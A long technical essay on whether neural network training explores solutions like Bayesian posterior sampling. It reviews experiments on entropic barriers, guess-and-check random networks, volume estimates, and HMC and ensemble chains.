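The noise therefore moves y as if the valley floor had height (T/2) ln g(y), and pushes y towards the wider parts of the valley. Di Carlo and colleagues' paper omits the factor ½ and gives T ln g(y). The factor follows from integrating the Gibbs density exp(−g(y)x²/(2T)) over x, which gives √(2πT/g(y)). The probability of y is therefore proportional to 1/√g(y), not 1/g(y), as the paper's formula implies. The error does not affect the direction of the force or the paper's measurements.

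The logarithms of the stiffnesses add up across directions. If 100 directions each become ten times stiffer in the middle of a path, a short stretch there has 10⁻⁵⁰ times the probability of an equally long stretch at the end. Even slight stiffening has a large effect if it occurs in enough directions. A 10% increase in each of 10,000 directions lowers the probability by a factor of about 10²⁰⁷.

These ratios do not depend on the temperature T. Heating makes an energy barrier easier to cross because the probability at the top is proportional to exp(−ΔL/T). But the effective height of an entropic barrier is itself proportional to T, so T cancels and the ratio in the first example stays at 10⁻⁵⁰ as long as the valley keeps its parabolic shape. Heating makes the weights move faster but does not make them more likely to be in the narrow part. A connected zero-loss set can therefore be practically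 impossible to explore. In very wide networks, noise can spread the weights over the relevant region in a time proportional to 1/T because the curvatures hardly vary there.

The uneven noise of SGD can confine the weights even more. Suppose the noise across the valley is proportional to g(y), so that x has the same variance τ everywhere. The average force along the valley is then −½τg′(y). Without noise along the valley to oppose this force, y would move to the nearest point where the walls are least steep and stay there, so SGD would settle in a flat region instead of sampling the valley.

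### SGD drifts back to the ends

Di Carlo and colleagues observed this force by placing networks at points along a path and training them with SGD, moving the weights back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. Moving them back after every step would have removed the sideways fluctuations that create the force. Without any correction, SGD wandered off the path.

With a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.02, the networks drifted back to the nearer end of the path. Those that started farther from the ends took longer. Near the end the drift went slightly uphill in loss, which a gradient force alone could not produce. Smaller batches and larger learning rates made the drift faster, as expected if the temperature is proportional to η/B. The drift was also stronger with momentum, which averages recent gradients, and with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each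 weight.

The effect of batch size B does not entirely fit the simple valley. If the force is proportional to 1/B, the time to return should grow in proportion to B, but Di Carlo and colleagues found that an exponential curve described it well. Small energy barriers could explain this, because the time to cross a barrier of height ΔL grows roughly as exp(ΔL/T), and 1/T is proportional to B. The loss rises towards the ends, so the drift probably reflects both entropic and energy barriers.

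In a second experiment, Di Carlo and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 for some number of epochs, copied it, and continued training the copies on the same data in different orders. As they made the copies later in training, the loss barrier on the straight line between the final networks shrank quickly, while the rise in curvature persisted. They found the same pattern with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Energy barriers thus seem to separate runs early in training, and entropic barriers become relatively more important later.

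These results are good evidence against free diffusion along the paths that Di Carlo and colleagues tested, but they do not rule out other routes. The method finds one path among many, and it may favour narrow ones. A network that can move in every direction might find a wider path, although an ordinary sampler did not find the winding connections that also existed in the committee machine near its interpolation threshold.

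The third assumption, that training lasts long enough, is also doubtful. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate η during training, and in the original training of these Wide ResNets it fell from 0.1 to 0.00016. The average squared movement due to noise in each step is proportional to η², so for equally noisy gradients it falls by a factor of about 390,000. Even after allowing for the momentum in that training, η/B was about 200 times as high in the drift experiment as at the end of ordinary training. The weights are therefore unlikely to diffuse far late in training, even where no barrier blocks them.

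### A million training runs compared with a million random draws

Even if no single training run explores the zero-loss set, the endpoints of many runs from different starting points might be distributed like random samples from it. In function space, the claim is that training finds a given function about as often as that function appears among random draws of weights that fit the training data.

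Mingard and colleagues tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each. They trained it on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and defined its function as its labels for 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible labellings. They trained the network a million times from random starts, stopping each run as soon as it classified all the training images correctly. For comparison, they drew a million functions from the network's infinite-width Gaussian process posterior.

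The two distributions were very similar. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The probabilities of individual functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total in each case.

This agreement is easier to reach than the number of possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one per image. Two methods with similar probabilities of error on each image will therefore give similar probabilities to the functions too. With an error rate below 2%, most of the images are unlikely to be misclassified by either method.

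In this experiment, SGD resembled the posterior more than it resembled the tangent kernel, which describes full training at infinite width with very small steps. The kernel's average error was 1.69%, but the functions it produced in ten million draws accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the very small steps caused the difference but had not established this.

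The match between training and the posterior held across several optimisers and architectures, including networks that classified clothing images and film reviews, but it was not exact. On a dataset of 301 radar readings, Adam had an average error of 4.59%, compared with 5.41% for the posterior.

### Guessing weights until they fit

A more direct test uses actual random networks. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew all the weights at random and kept only networks that classified every training example correctly. This method, which they call guess and check, samples exactly from the prior restricted to networks with zero training error, and it uses no Markov chain that could get stuck.

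A short calculation shows why such networks might do well on new data. A network that gets a share ε of inputs wrong fits N random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^N, or about exp(−εN). Averaged over training sets, the share of random weight settings that have an error of at least ε and still fit the data is at most about exp(−εN). If the share p of all settings that fit is much larger than this, most of the networks that fit have an error below ε, so their typical error is at most about ln(1/p)/N. For example, if one random network in e⁵⁰ fits 1,000 examples, most of those that fit get no more than about 5% of new inputs wrong. If the networks were no better than coin tossing, p would be 2^(−N) and the bound would be 69%, which is uninformative because coin tossing gets only 50% wrong. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a theorem of this kind from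 the probability that a random network fits the data.

The method needs so many draws that it is practical only for tiny datasets. A classifier that labels images by coin toss fits 32 examples about once in four billion tries. Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, and 2 to 32 training images from two classes. They reported that the guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD. Based on this result, they proposed the volume hypothesis, which attributes good generalisation mainly to the large volume of good solutions and only secondarily to SGD.

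The comparison depended on sorting the networks by loss. In a presentation of the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the researchers acknowledge that SGD does much better without this sorting, because most of the guessed networks have a higher loss. This difference matters for sampling because a fair sample has to reproduce the mix of high and low losses as well as the accuracy at each loss.

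Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs very large. An example's gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the output for the correct class minus the output for the incorrect one. For z = 1 this factor is 0.27, but if all outputs are 20 times as large, z is 20 and the factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. SGD therefore practically stopped as soon as it fitted the training images, which left little room for error on new ones.

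Peleg and Hein compared SGD with guess and check on 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. Under the original initialisation, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation that scales the weights to suit each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change which class has the largest output. Running SGD on guessed networks that already fitted every training image also improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

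This last result suggests another explanation for late improvements like grokking. The training error was zero from the start, but the loss was still positive, so SGD kept lowering it and increasing the margin between the classes. This made the network more accurate without it having to diffuse among solutions of equal loss.

Widening the networks made those trained by SGD more accurate but hardly changed the accuracy of guessed networks or the probability of guessing one that fits. The benefit of extra width in these experiments therefore came from which solutions SGD finds. Extra depth reduced the accuracy of guessed networks and either reduced or did not change that of trained ones. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture and do not claim that it holds for larger datasets.

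### More data narrows the gap

The small-data experiments and the main comparison by Mingard and colleagues select random networks by different criteria, which may explain why the small-data results seem to contradict the close agreement that Mingard and colleagues found. Guess and check accepts any network that assigns every training image to the correct class. In the main comparison by Mingard and colleagues, the posterior treats the labels as the numbers +1 and −1, so it favours networks whose outputs are close to these values and excludes many that barely classify an image correctly. The amount of data also differs, with 16 images in the small-data experiments and 10,000 in the comparison by Mingard and colleagues.

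The binary-weight experiments of Pakman and colleagues covered dataset sizes in between. Their counting method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, is a random walk that keeps a running estimate g of the number of weight settings with each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a move with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio exceeds 1, and raises the estimate for its current combination at every step. This pushes the walk away from common combinations towards rare ones. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, g gives the relative number of weight settings with each combination.

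For their base network, with about 76,000 weights, the most common test accuracy among random solutions rose towards that of SGD:

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, SGD | Clothing, random | Clothing, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 31.7% | 56.3% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 67.3% | 75.7% |

The gap narrowed mostly between 30 and 300 images, then grew slightly on the clothing images, from 7.3 to 8.4 points. The test accuracies of random solutions also varied less as the dataset grew. Unlike Peleg and Hein, Pakman and colleagues found that random solutions were more accurate in wider networks, so the effect of width seems to depend on the architecture or the data.

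Pakman and colleagues also cite a study by Yang and colleagues that estimated the density of low-loss networks on larger datasets. In many cases, typical networks in that study were at least as accurate as networks trained with well-tuned SGD, although in one example this advantage disappeared when the networks were wide enough. Together, the results suggest that training and random draws give more similar accuracies as the data increase. Similar average accuracy is still a weak test of whether training samples the solutions, since two distributions can have the same average and contain very different networks.

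Random sampling in these comparisons took a lot of computation. The slowest Wang–Landau run took 645 hours and almost a billion steps per random walker, for a network with about 152,000 weights and 600 training images. Training such a network on 600 images takes much less computation.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Guess and check is infeasible for large networks, but one can estimate the volume of the region in weight space around a trained network where its outputs stay nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights, choose a random direction, and measure the distance r at which the outputs have changed by more than a set amount. In n dimensions, the region's volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions.

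This average is very hard to estimate because a few rare directions dominate it. For example, suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions has half of its axes of length 1 and half of length 0.01. A typical direction has a component along every axis, so it reaches the boundary at a distance of about 0.014, but a ball with the same volume would have a radius of 0.1. An estimate from typical directions would therefore underestimate the volume by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰. To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose favour flatter directions, using information that the Adam optimiser already stores, and correct for this choice afterwards.

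The correction made the estimates much larger, but nobody knows how close they are to the true volumes. A method of this kind can easily underestimate a volume but seldom overestimates it by a large factor, so the tiny probability estimated for Pythia 31M should be read as a rough lower limit. The method also counts only weights that a straight line from the trained network can reach without the behaviour changing too much on the way. It therefore misses parts of the valley that only a curved path can reach, as well as all the copies that symmetries produce.

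To test whether poor solutions take up less volume, Scherlis and Belrose "poisoned" an image network with 3.4 million weights. They added a term to its loss that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images, so that it fitted the training data but did worse on new data. By the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller estimated volume than a normal one, although its volume had been larger for much of training. It became smaller at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the separate set also diverged strongly from the loss on ordinary validation images.

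This agrees with the volume hypothesis but does not show that training reaches solutions in proportion to their volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that, even if the hypothesis is true, flatter minima may exist that gradient descent does not find. Many small minima can together hold more volume than a few large ones, so the size of one region does not determine how often a random draw would produce that kind of solution.

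Scherlis and Belrose think that training probably does not sample from the posterior over weights. Their example is gradient flow in a bowl with unequal curvatures. If the starting weights have a standard Gaussian distribution, then after time t their variance in a direction with curvature h is exp(−2ht). With curvatures of 1 and 2, the variances differ by a factor of about 22,000 at t = 5, but would differ by a factor of only 2 in the Gibbs distribution. They find a weaker claim more plausible, namely that the chance of training ending in a basin is proportional to the basin's volume under the prior, even if the weights within it have the wrong distribution. A direct test would have to measure the volume of the starting points that lead to each behaviour, which they propose but did not do.

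### Similar predictions without equilibrium

Diffusion describes how one run moves over time, whereas Mingard and colleagues compared the results of a million separate runs. Entropic barriers can stop a single run from exploring the solutions without affecting exploration by many runs, because each run starts from new random weights. These starting weights supply the variety that a Markov chain would have to produce by moving. Training a linear model from random starts can even give exact posterior samples, although no run moves among the solutions after reaching one.

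For nonlinear networks, the predictions can have the right distribution even if the weights do not. Suppose one function occupies 1,000 regions of the zero-loss set and another occupies 100, all of equal volume. If training can reach only ten regions of the first and one of the second, each equally often, it finds the two functions in the correct ratio of ten to one but misses 99% of the volume. An average over the weights could then be far off, even though comparing predictions would reveal no error.

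The match may also depend on the inputs used to test it. Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, but such networks may label other images differently. The regions that training misses could contain many networks that behave normally on those 100 images but differently on unusual inputs, where uncertainty estimates are most useful.

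Separate training runs can therefore be a reasonable substitute for samples when only predictions on familiar data matter and there is enough such data. But each run provides only one approximate sample. Continuing the same run is a poor way to get another, because the noise is weak by the end of training and tends to keep the weights near the solution already found.

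## Monte Carlo sampling of Bayesian neural networks

Repeated training gives a varied set of networks, but not necessarily with each kind of solution in proportion to its posterior probability. A Markov chain guarantees these proportions in the long run. Since 2021, several groups have run chains on real image, text and tabular data, often with good predictions. It is much harder to show that the chains ran long enough to cover the posterior.

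### How to judge whether a chain has equilibrated

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of an ordinary network, so researchers have to judge a chain by its own output. The effective sample size measures how many independent draws the chain is equivalent to, which depends on how quickly its states become uncorrelated. If the correlation with an earlier state is multiplied by ρ at every step, N steps give an effective sample size of about N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 53 independent draws.

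Since a single chain cannot reveal regions that it never visited, researchers start several from different points and compare them. The usual statistic is R̂, which goes back to work by Gelman and Rubin in 1992. It applies to any single number that depends on the weights, such as one weight, or the probability that the network gives to "cat" for one test image. Let W be the average variance of this number within a chain, and V the variance of the chains' means. For M long chains,

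R̂ = 1 + ((M + 1)/M) · V/W.

Many statisticians use the square root of this. If all the chains sample the same distribution, V shrinks towards zero as the chains get longer, and R̂ tends to 1.

A common rule accepts values of the Gelman–Rubin statistic below 1.1. With three chains, the spread of the chains' means must then be less than about 27% of the spread within a chain. The rule is lenient, because three chains that explore the same distribution reach 1.1 on average once each has the equivalent of about 13 independent draws. A value above 1.1 can mean that the chains are in separate regions or only that they are moving slowly.

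R̂ can differ greatly between weights and predictions. For the two-weight network with output abx, at T = 0.05 and with a standard Gaussian prior, one chain on each branch of the hyperbola gives means of a of about 1.1 and −1.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.48 within each chain. R̂ is therefore about 17 for a, but 1 for the product ab. The chains' predictions agree and are correct because the two branches are copies of each other.

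The branches compute different functions if we change the hidden unit to a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and halves negative ones. For the training example with input 1 and target 1, solutions with positive weights still have ab = 1, but solutions with negative weights now have ab = 2. Both output x for any positive input x, but at x = −1 the first outputs −0.5 and the second outputs −2. Chains on different branches therefore agree on every positive test input and disagree on every negative one, so R̂ for predictions depends on the choice of test inputs.

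If every chain starts with positive weights, R̂ is 1 for both weights and for all predictions, and all the chains predict −0.5 at x = −1. The correct mean prediction at low temperature is −1.03, because the positive branch holds about 65% of the posterior probability and the negative branch holds 35%. Comparing chains can reveal a region only if at least one of them has found it.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on image and text networks

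The most computationally intensive attempt to sample such a posterior is by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They ran HMC on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and on a text network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Most samplers for large networks save computation by estimating gradients from minibatches and leaving out the Metropolis step, but both shortcuts change the distribution the chain samples. Izmailov and colleagues computed every gradient from the full training set (40,960 images for CIFAR-10) and kept the Metropolis step.

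Izmailov and colleagues chose the length of each HMC move by analogy with a Gaussian. In a Gaussian bowl of standard deviation s, a frictionless ball of unit mass oscillates with period 2πs. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on its random initial momentum, so stopping it there gives an independent sample. They assumed that the posterior has roughly the same scale as the prior, which turned out to hold for most of the sampled weights. With a prior variance of 1/5, the quarter period is about 0.70. Accurate simulation needed time steps of 0.00001, so each proposed sample took 70,248 steps.

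Every step needs a gradient over the whole training set, so it takes about as much computation as an epoch of training. Each of the three CIFAR-10 chains made 290 proposals, of which the first 50 were warm-up. Together, the chains took about 61 million epochs' worth of computation, equivalent to 122,000 ordinary training runs of 500 epochs each. A single proposal took as much computation as 140 training runs. On 512 of Google's TPU chips, each proposal took about an hour, so 290 proposals took about 12 days.

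The next table compares one HMC chain with methods that need less computation, using ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Agreement is the share of images on which a method's most likely class matches that of the HMC samples. The HMC chain is compared with the other two chains.

| Method | Epochs | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained by SGD | 500 | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| 50 separately trained networks, averaged | 25,000 | 88.5% | 91.5% |
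| Langevin dynamics with minibatches, one chain | 10,000 | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| HMC, one chain | 20.4 million | 89.6% | 94.0% |

The HMC chain was the most accurate, but the minibatch sampler came within 0.3 points of it with about a two-thousandth of the computation. Most of the predictive benefit of sampling therefore took little computation, and HMC's extra computation mainly gave a closer approximation to the posterior.

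R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. Most individual weights also showed no sign of poor mixing, but a few had very large R̂ values, up to around 60 on CIFAR-10. With three chains, an R̂ of 60 means that the chains' means differ by nearly seven times the spread within a chain. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one long chain. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior has connected regions containing many different functions, and that HMC can move through them. When they plotted the posterior in a plane through three samples from the same chain, the samples appeared to lie in isolated regions. HMC is very unlikely to jump between such regions, so the chain had probably gone around the barriers through other dimensions.

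Mixing was better for the text network, which has many more weights than training reviews, than for the ResNet. This fits the result for the committee machine, where spare weights removed the sampler's difficulty. But the two networks also differ in architecture, data and task, so the comparison is only weak evidence about over-parametrisation.

The chains also sampled weights with a loss well above the minimum. At T = 1, which Izmailov and colleagues define as the ordinary posterior, the samples had a higher training loss than networks trained by SGD. In a bowl with d curved directions, thermal motion raises the loss by dT/2 on average, which is large for a network with many weights. Sampling closer to the minimum takes more computation. For the text network, they reduced the time step from 10⁻⁵ at T = 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 0.03, so a move of the same length took 33 times as many steps. Good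 mixing at T = 1 is therefore limited evidence about sampling the zero-loss set. In the committee machine near its interpolation threshold, HMC moved freely at intermediate temperatures and froze at low ones.

### Did the chains cover the posterior?

About four years later, in the online essay *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argued that the HMC chains did not sample the posterior. Bushnaq starts from the claim that the HMC samples generalised worse than networks trained by SGD, and finds this implausible because Bayesian updating is the best possible use of the data. Bushnaq also accepts a version of the volume hypothesis, on which a correct sampler should do at least as well as SGD. Bushnaq guesses that the chains jump rapidly between basins and spend too much time in small ones, which hold worse solutions, and cites the high R̂ values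 for some weights as evidence.

HMC was more accurate than SGD on ordinary test images, at 89.6% against 83.4%. The claim that it does worse holds only for deliberately corrupted images, such as those with added noise or blur. On these, HMC averaged 70.9%, about the same as a single SGD network and six points below the average of 50 trained networks. At high levels of corruption, a single SGD network did better than HMC. These results are consistent with the optimality of Bayesian updating, which assumes that the model is right and that test data come from the same source as training data.

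Izmailov and colleagues also give a different explanation for the poor results on corrupted images. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and added noise to the test images. At one noise level, SGD was still nearly 60% accurate, while a single HMC sample was only about 20% accurate. When they lowered the temperature to 0.001, HMC did about as well as SGD. This suggests that samples at T = 1 are fragile because they fit the training data less closely, which would explain the poor results without assuming that the chain gave the basins the wrong weights.

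The proposed mechanism is also unlikely. At equilibrium, HMC with a Metropolis step moves from a large basin to a small one exactly as often as it moves back. A chain that crossed rapidly between basins would therefore soon spend the right share of its time in each. Large values of R̂ for the weights suggest instead that chains stay near where they started.

Bushnaq is right, however, that chains can mix well in predictions without covering the posterior, as the leaky network shows. A high R̂ in weights does not establish poor coverage either, because it can result from chains missing copies of the same solution rather than different functions. The predictions also contain some warning signs. About 9% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 had an R̂ of 1.1 or more, and each chain disagreed with the other two on the most likely class for 6% of the test images. Izmailov and colleagues write that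 they found no evidence of poor mixing in predictions. That seems too strong, although slow chains could also produce these numbers. They acknowledge that a sampler can always miss regions that contain most of the posterior.

One of their smaller experiments tests coverage better than they point out. They drew a network's weights at random from the prior, used the network to generate 120 noisy data points, and ran two HMC chains on these data with the same prior and noise level. The generating weights are therefore an exact draw from the posterior, and the chains did not use them. If both chains had missed a region of the posterior, their predictions could have conflicted with the generating function. Instead, the two chains made almost identical predictions, and the generating function stayed within three standard deviations of the mean prediction. The network had about 20,600 weights, or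 170 per data point, so this is evidence that heavy over-parametrisation can make predictions easy to sample. However, the experiment used only one draw on a one-dimensional problem, and three standard deviations is a wide margin. Starting more chains at the generating weights would make the test stricter.

In other experiments, HMC performed worse on wider networks. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units to 500 points from a one-dimensional function. The widest network had about 6,000 weights, or 12 per data point. As width increased, HMC's uncertainty intervals became too narrow and covered the true function less often. Outside the range of the training data, the wide networks' intervals almost never covered it. Sheinkman and Wade suggest poor mixing as a possible cause. Poor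 mixing would be compatible with the theorems on very wide networks, because they establish that the posterior over weights is simple only after a change of variables, and HMC here sampled the original weights.

### Starting chains from trained networks

Chains that start from random weights often fail completely. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this on small tables of numerical data with NUTS, a version of HMC that sets the length of its own moves. Their first test was only whether a chain predicted better than a linear model. With tanh units, at least 82% of the chains passed in the smallest networks. In networks with three layers of 32 units, only 31% and 39% passed on two of the datasets, and with ReLU units none did. Many ReLU chains got stuck almost immediately, because an inactive unit has zero gradient and gives the sampler no direction to move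 in. The prior may have made this worse, since its variance did not depend on layer width.

Sommer and colleagues therefore trained several networks first, started one chain from each, and called the result a Bayesian deep ensemble. The chains needed only 100 warm-up steps, compared with 10,000 for the best chains from random starts, and no ReLU chain got stuck. On a dataset of aerofoil noise, sampling reduced the typical prediction error from 0.24 for the trained networks alone to 0.21. The average log density that the predictions gave to new measurements, a score that also reflects how realistic the predicted uncertainty is, rose from 0.19 to 0.58.

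In a seven-layer network, the chains stayed in separate regions for the weights of the first layer, mixed much better in the middle layers, and became more confined again in the last. Sommer and colleagues conjecture that the inputs and outputs fix the roles of the units closest to them, while units in the middle can exchange roles. The difference between layers also makes an average of R̂ over all weights misleading. R̂ divides by the within-chain variance, which is large in the middle layers, so good values there can hide poor mixing in the first layer.

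Sommer and colleagues argue that a diagnostic should not penalise disagreement between chains, because the chains stay in different regions. They split each chain into four parts and compute R̂ from those parts. This tests whether a chain has settled in its own region, but no longer whether different regions have the right share of the samples. If no chain leaves its region, the number of training runs that ended in a region determines that region's share of the samples.

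This error occurs in the leaky network. The sign of a + b still determines which branch gradient flow reaches, so from symmetric random starts, half of the training runs reach each branch. Each chain started from one of these solutions samples its own branch correctly and passes the split test. But the pooled chains predict −1.25 at x = −1, while the correct mean is −1.03. Running more chains does not correct this, and running them for longer helps only if they cross the barrier. Varied starting points are still useful, because chains on a single branch predict −0.5, which is a larger error.

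In 2025 the same group replaced NUTS with microcanonical Langevin dynamics, which keeps the total energy fixed and uses noise only to change the direction of motion. Kobialka and colleagues used this version for their largest runs. They cite a 2026 follow-up on whether the method can work with minibatch gradients.

### How spare neurons reshape the posterior

Kobialka and colleagues varied the network's size to see how the posterior changes. They call a network "overparametrized" when it has more hidden neurons than it needs to represent the function, not when it has more weights than training examples. Their main network for the aerofoil data has four hidden layers of 16 units, or about 950 weights, for about 1,050 training examples. It has spare neurons but is not heavily over-parametrised in the usual sense.

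One of their results concerns the balance between layers. Gradient flow preserves any initial imbalance between the incoming and outgoing weights of a unit, but under the posterior the average imbalance has a fixed value. Take a ReLU network without bias terms whose weights all have a Gaussian prior of variance τ². If W_l is the list of weights in layer l and d_l their number, then

E|W_l|² − E|W_(l+1)|² = τ²(d_l − d_(l+1)),

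where E stands for the posterior average. Two neighbouring layers with equally many weights therefore have the same average squared length.

The proof uses the fact that multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. As a result, the inner product W_l · ∇L of a layer's weights with their part of the loss gradient is the same for every layer, where L is the negative log probability of the data. Integration by parts then gives E[W_l · ∇L] + E|W_l|²/τ² = d_l for each layer, and subtracting the equations for two neighbouring layers gives the result. The formula also provides a simple check on a sampler, since samples that clearly violate it cannot come from the full posterior. But a sampler can pass this check without covering the full posterior. In the two-weight network, for example, the formula requires a² and b²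 to have the same average, which is already true on a single branch.

A large network can contain k copies of a neuron that a smaller network needs only once. If copy m has √ρ_m times the incoming and outgoing weights of the original, it contributes ρ_m times as much to the output. If the shares ρ_m add up to 1, the function and the total squared length of the weights are unchanged, so every choice of shares has the same posterior density. A single solution of the small network thus becomes a continuous surface of equally probable solutions, along which a sampler can move without passing through regions of lower density.

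According to Kobialka and colleagues, the shares near this surface follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1. For a network with p inputs and one output, the distribution's parameter is (p + 1)/2 per copy, and a larger parameter makes the shares more even. With ten copies, the shares have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 5.4 percentage points with 5 inputs and 1.3 points with 99 inputs. The copies therefore divide the weight almost equally when the network has many inputs.

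Part of the derivation is heuristic. On the surface itself, the Dirichlet parameter is only ½, which allows very uneven shares. Kobialka and colleagues get the larger value by arguing that there is more volume around longer copies, but a thin tube of constant thickness has nearly the same cross-section everywhere. There is another reason to expect the larger value when the prior dominates. Copies that the data barely constrain should divide the weight as random draws from the prior would, and if each copy consists of p + 1 independent Gaussian weights, the copies' shares of the total squared length follow exactly the Dirichlet distribution with that value.

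The same reasoning explains why individual weights in larger networks look as if they were drawn from the prior. The data constrain only some directions in weight space, and in the others the posterior keeps the prior's variance. In a linear model with n examples and m weights, at least m − n directions are unconstrained, so the average posterior variance of a weight is at least a fraction 1 − n/m of its prior variance. With ten weights per example, this lower bound is 90%. In the experiments, weights in the middle layers had nearly Gaussian distributions centred on zero, but those in the first and last layers often did not.

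The network may still have learned from the data, because the information can lie in the relations between weights. In the wide version of the two-weight network, each weight looks almost like a prior draw, even though the sum of the products is fixed. Kobialka and colleagues found many such correlations in their samples.

### Ten thousand chains

Kobialka and colleagues ran 10,000 chains of 1,000 samples each on the aerofoil data, 8,000 chains on a set of radar readings, and 1,000 chains each on bicycle-hire data and clothing images. For the aerofoil data, plots of pairs of weights showed sharp, separate ridges for a small network but mostly smooth clouds without gaps for the larger one. They take the clouds as a sign that the posterior is a smooth, connected surface.

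Plots of one or two weights cannot establish this. For example, the product of three independent standard Gaussian weights is positive for some settings and negative for others. These two sets of settings do not overlap, yet each weight and each pair of weights has exactly the same distribution in both. A network with hundreds of weights could have many separate regions that look identical in every such plot. The plots also pool thousands of chains, so a smooth cloud does not show that any single chain can cross it.

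Kobialka and colleagues also measured how predictions improved as they added chains. The log density on test data rose quickly and had nearly levelled off after 10 to 20 chains, although it kept rising slowly up to 10,000 chains. They conclude that sampling an approximate posterior is feasible in practice.

Error that levels off as chains are added is weak evidence of coverage, because almost any ensemble shows this pattern. If each chain's average prediction is an independent draw from a distribution with variance s² and a mean that differs from the truth by c, the expected squared error after averaging k chains is c² + s²/k. Ten chains achieve 90% of the possible improvement and 20 chains achieve 95%, whatever the distribution. The curve would have the same shape whether the starting points led to all the important regions or only a few. In the leaky network, pooled chains would settle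 at −1.25 as smoothly as correct samples would at −1.03.

Running more chains helps find regions that training rarely reaches. If one start in 100 leads to a region, three chains miss it 97% of the time, while 1,000 chains miss it about once in 23,000 attempts. But no number of chains will find a region that training never leads to. In the binary perceptron, nearly all solutions are ones that known algorithms do not find.

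The runs are stronger evidence that sampling around trained networks is useful. On the aerofoil data, one chain took about 12 times as long as training one network. With equal computing time, ten chains reached a log density of 0.77 and an error of 0.14, compared with 0.03 and 0.29 for 125 trained networks. On the radar readings, a single chain scored better than 8,000 trained networks. The variation around a trained network therefore contains useful information that repeated training does not provide. On CIFAR-10, with a small ResNet of about 76,000 weights, a minibatch sampler improved the accuracy of ten networks from 82.2% to 82.7%, using about 25% more computing time.

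This is far less computation than in the HMC experiment, where a single proposal took as much as 140 training runs. In the tabular tests, the networks are much smaller, and the chains start from solutions and do not have to move between them. The minibatch sampler for the ResNet also allows some error in its target distribution. How much harder sampling is than training therefore depends heavily on what counts as a sample. Finding useful variation around known solutions may take about as much computation as training, or ten times more, but nobody has shown how much it takes to sample every region of an ordinary network's posterior in the right proportion.

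### Paths between approximate posteriors

Another way to study the connections between regions is to move a whole distribution of weights from one solution to another. Ryum and Kang did this for ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, using variational inference rather than Monte Carlo. They used an optimiser to fit an independent Gaussian to each weight, which ignores correlations between weights and gives each network a list of means and a list of standard deviations. They then moved both lists in equal steps from one network's values to another's.

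At 32 times the usual width, the mean networks were fairly well connected after recalibration, but predictions averaged over 128 random draws of the weights had a large barrier. This is because the signal is weaker in the middle of the path. Each network's weight matrix produces almost no output from the other's activations, so the squared size of a layer's output, relative to its input, falls to about a quarter of its usual value. The random variation in the weights stays the same, so the noise is about four times as strong relative to the signal.

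Ryum and Kang then reduced the standard deviations along the path, to half their usual size at the midpoint, and most of the barrier disappeared. Since the means and both endpoints were unchanged, the barrier came mainly from the choice of path. The experiment therefore does not show that the two posteriors lie in separate regions. The connected path of means also does not show that a Markov chain could travel between them, because the true posterior has correlations that the independent Gaussians omit, and a chain would also have to find the path.

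### Samplers that come to rest on the zero-loss set

Some newer methods target minima directly. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler called DIMS that treats the weights as a particle on the loss surface. The particle starts at a trained solution with a random velocity. Gravity pulls it downhill, and friction, which is stronger at high speed, gradually removes its energy until it stops. Different initial velocities lead to different resting points, and a fast enough particle can cross a barrier into another valley. Under mild conditions, the particle almost always ends at a local minimum.

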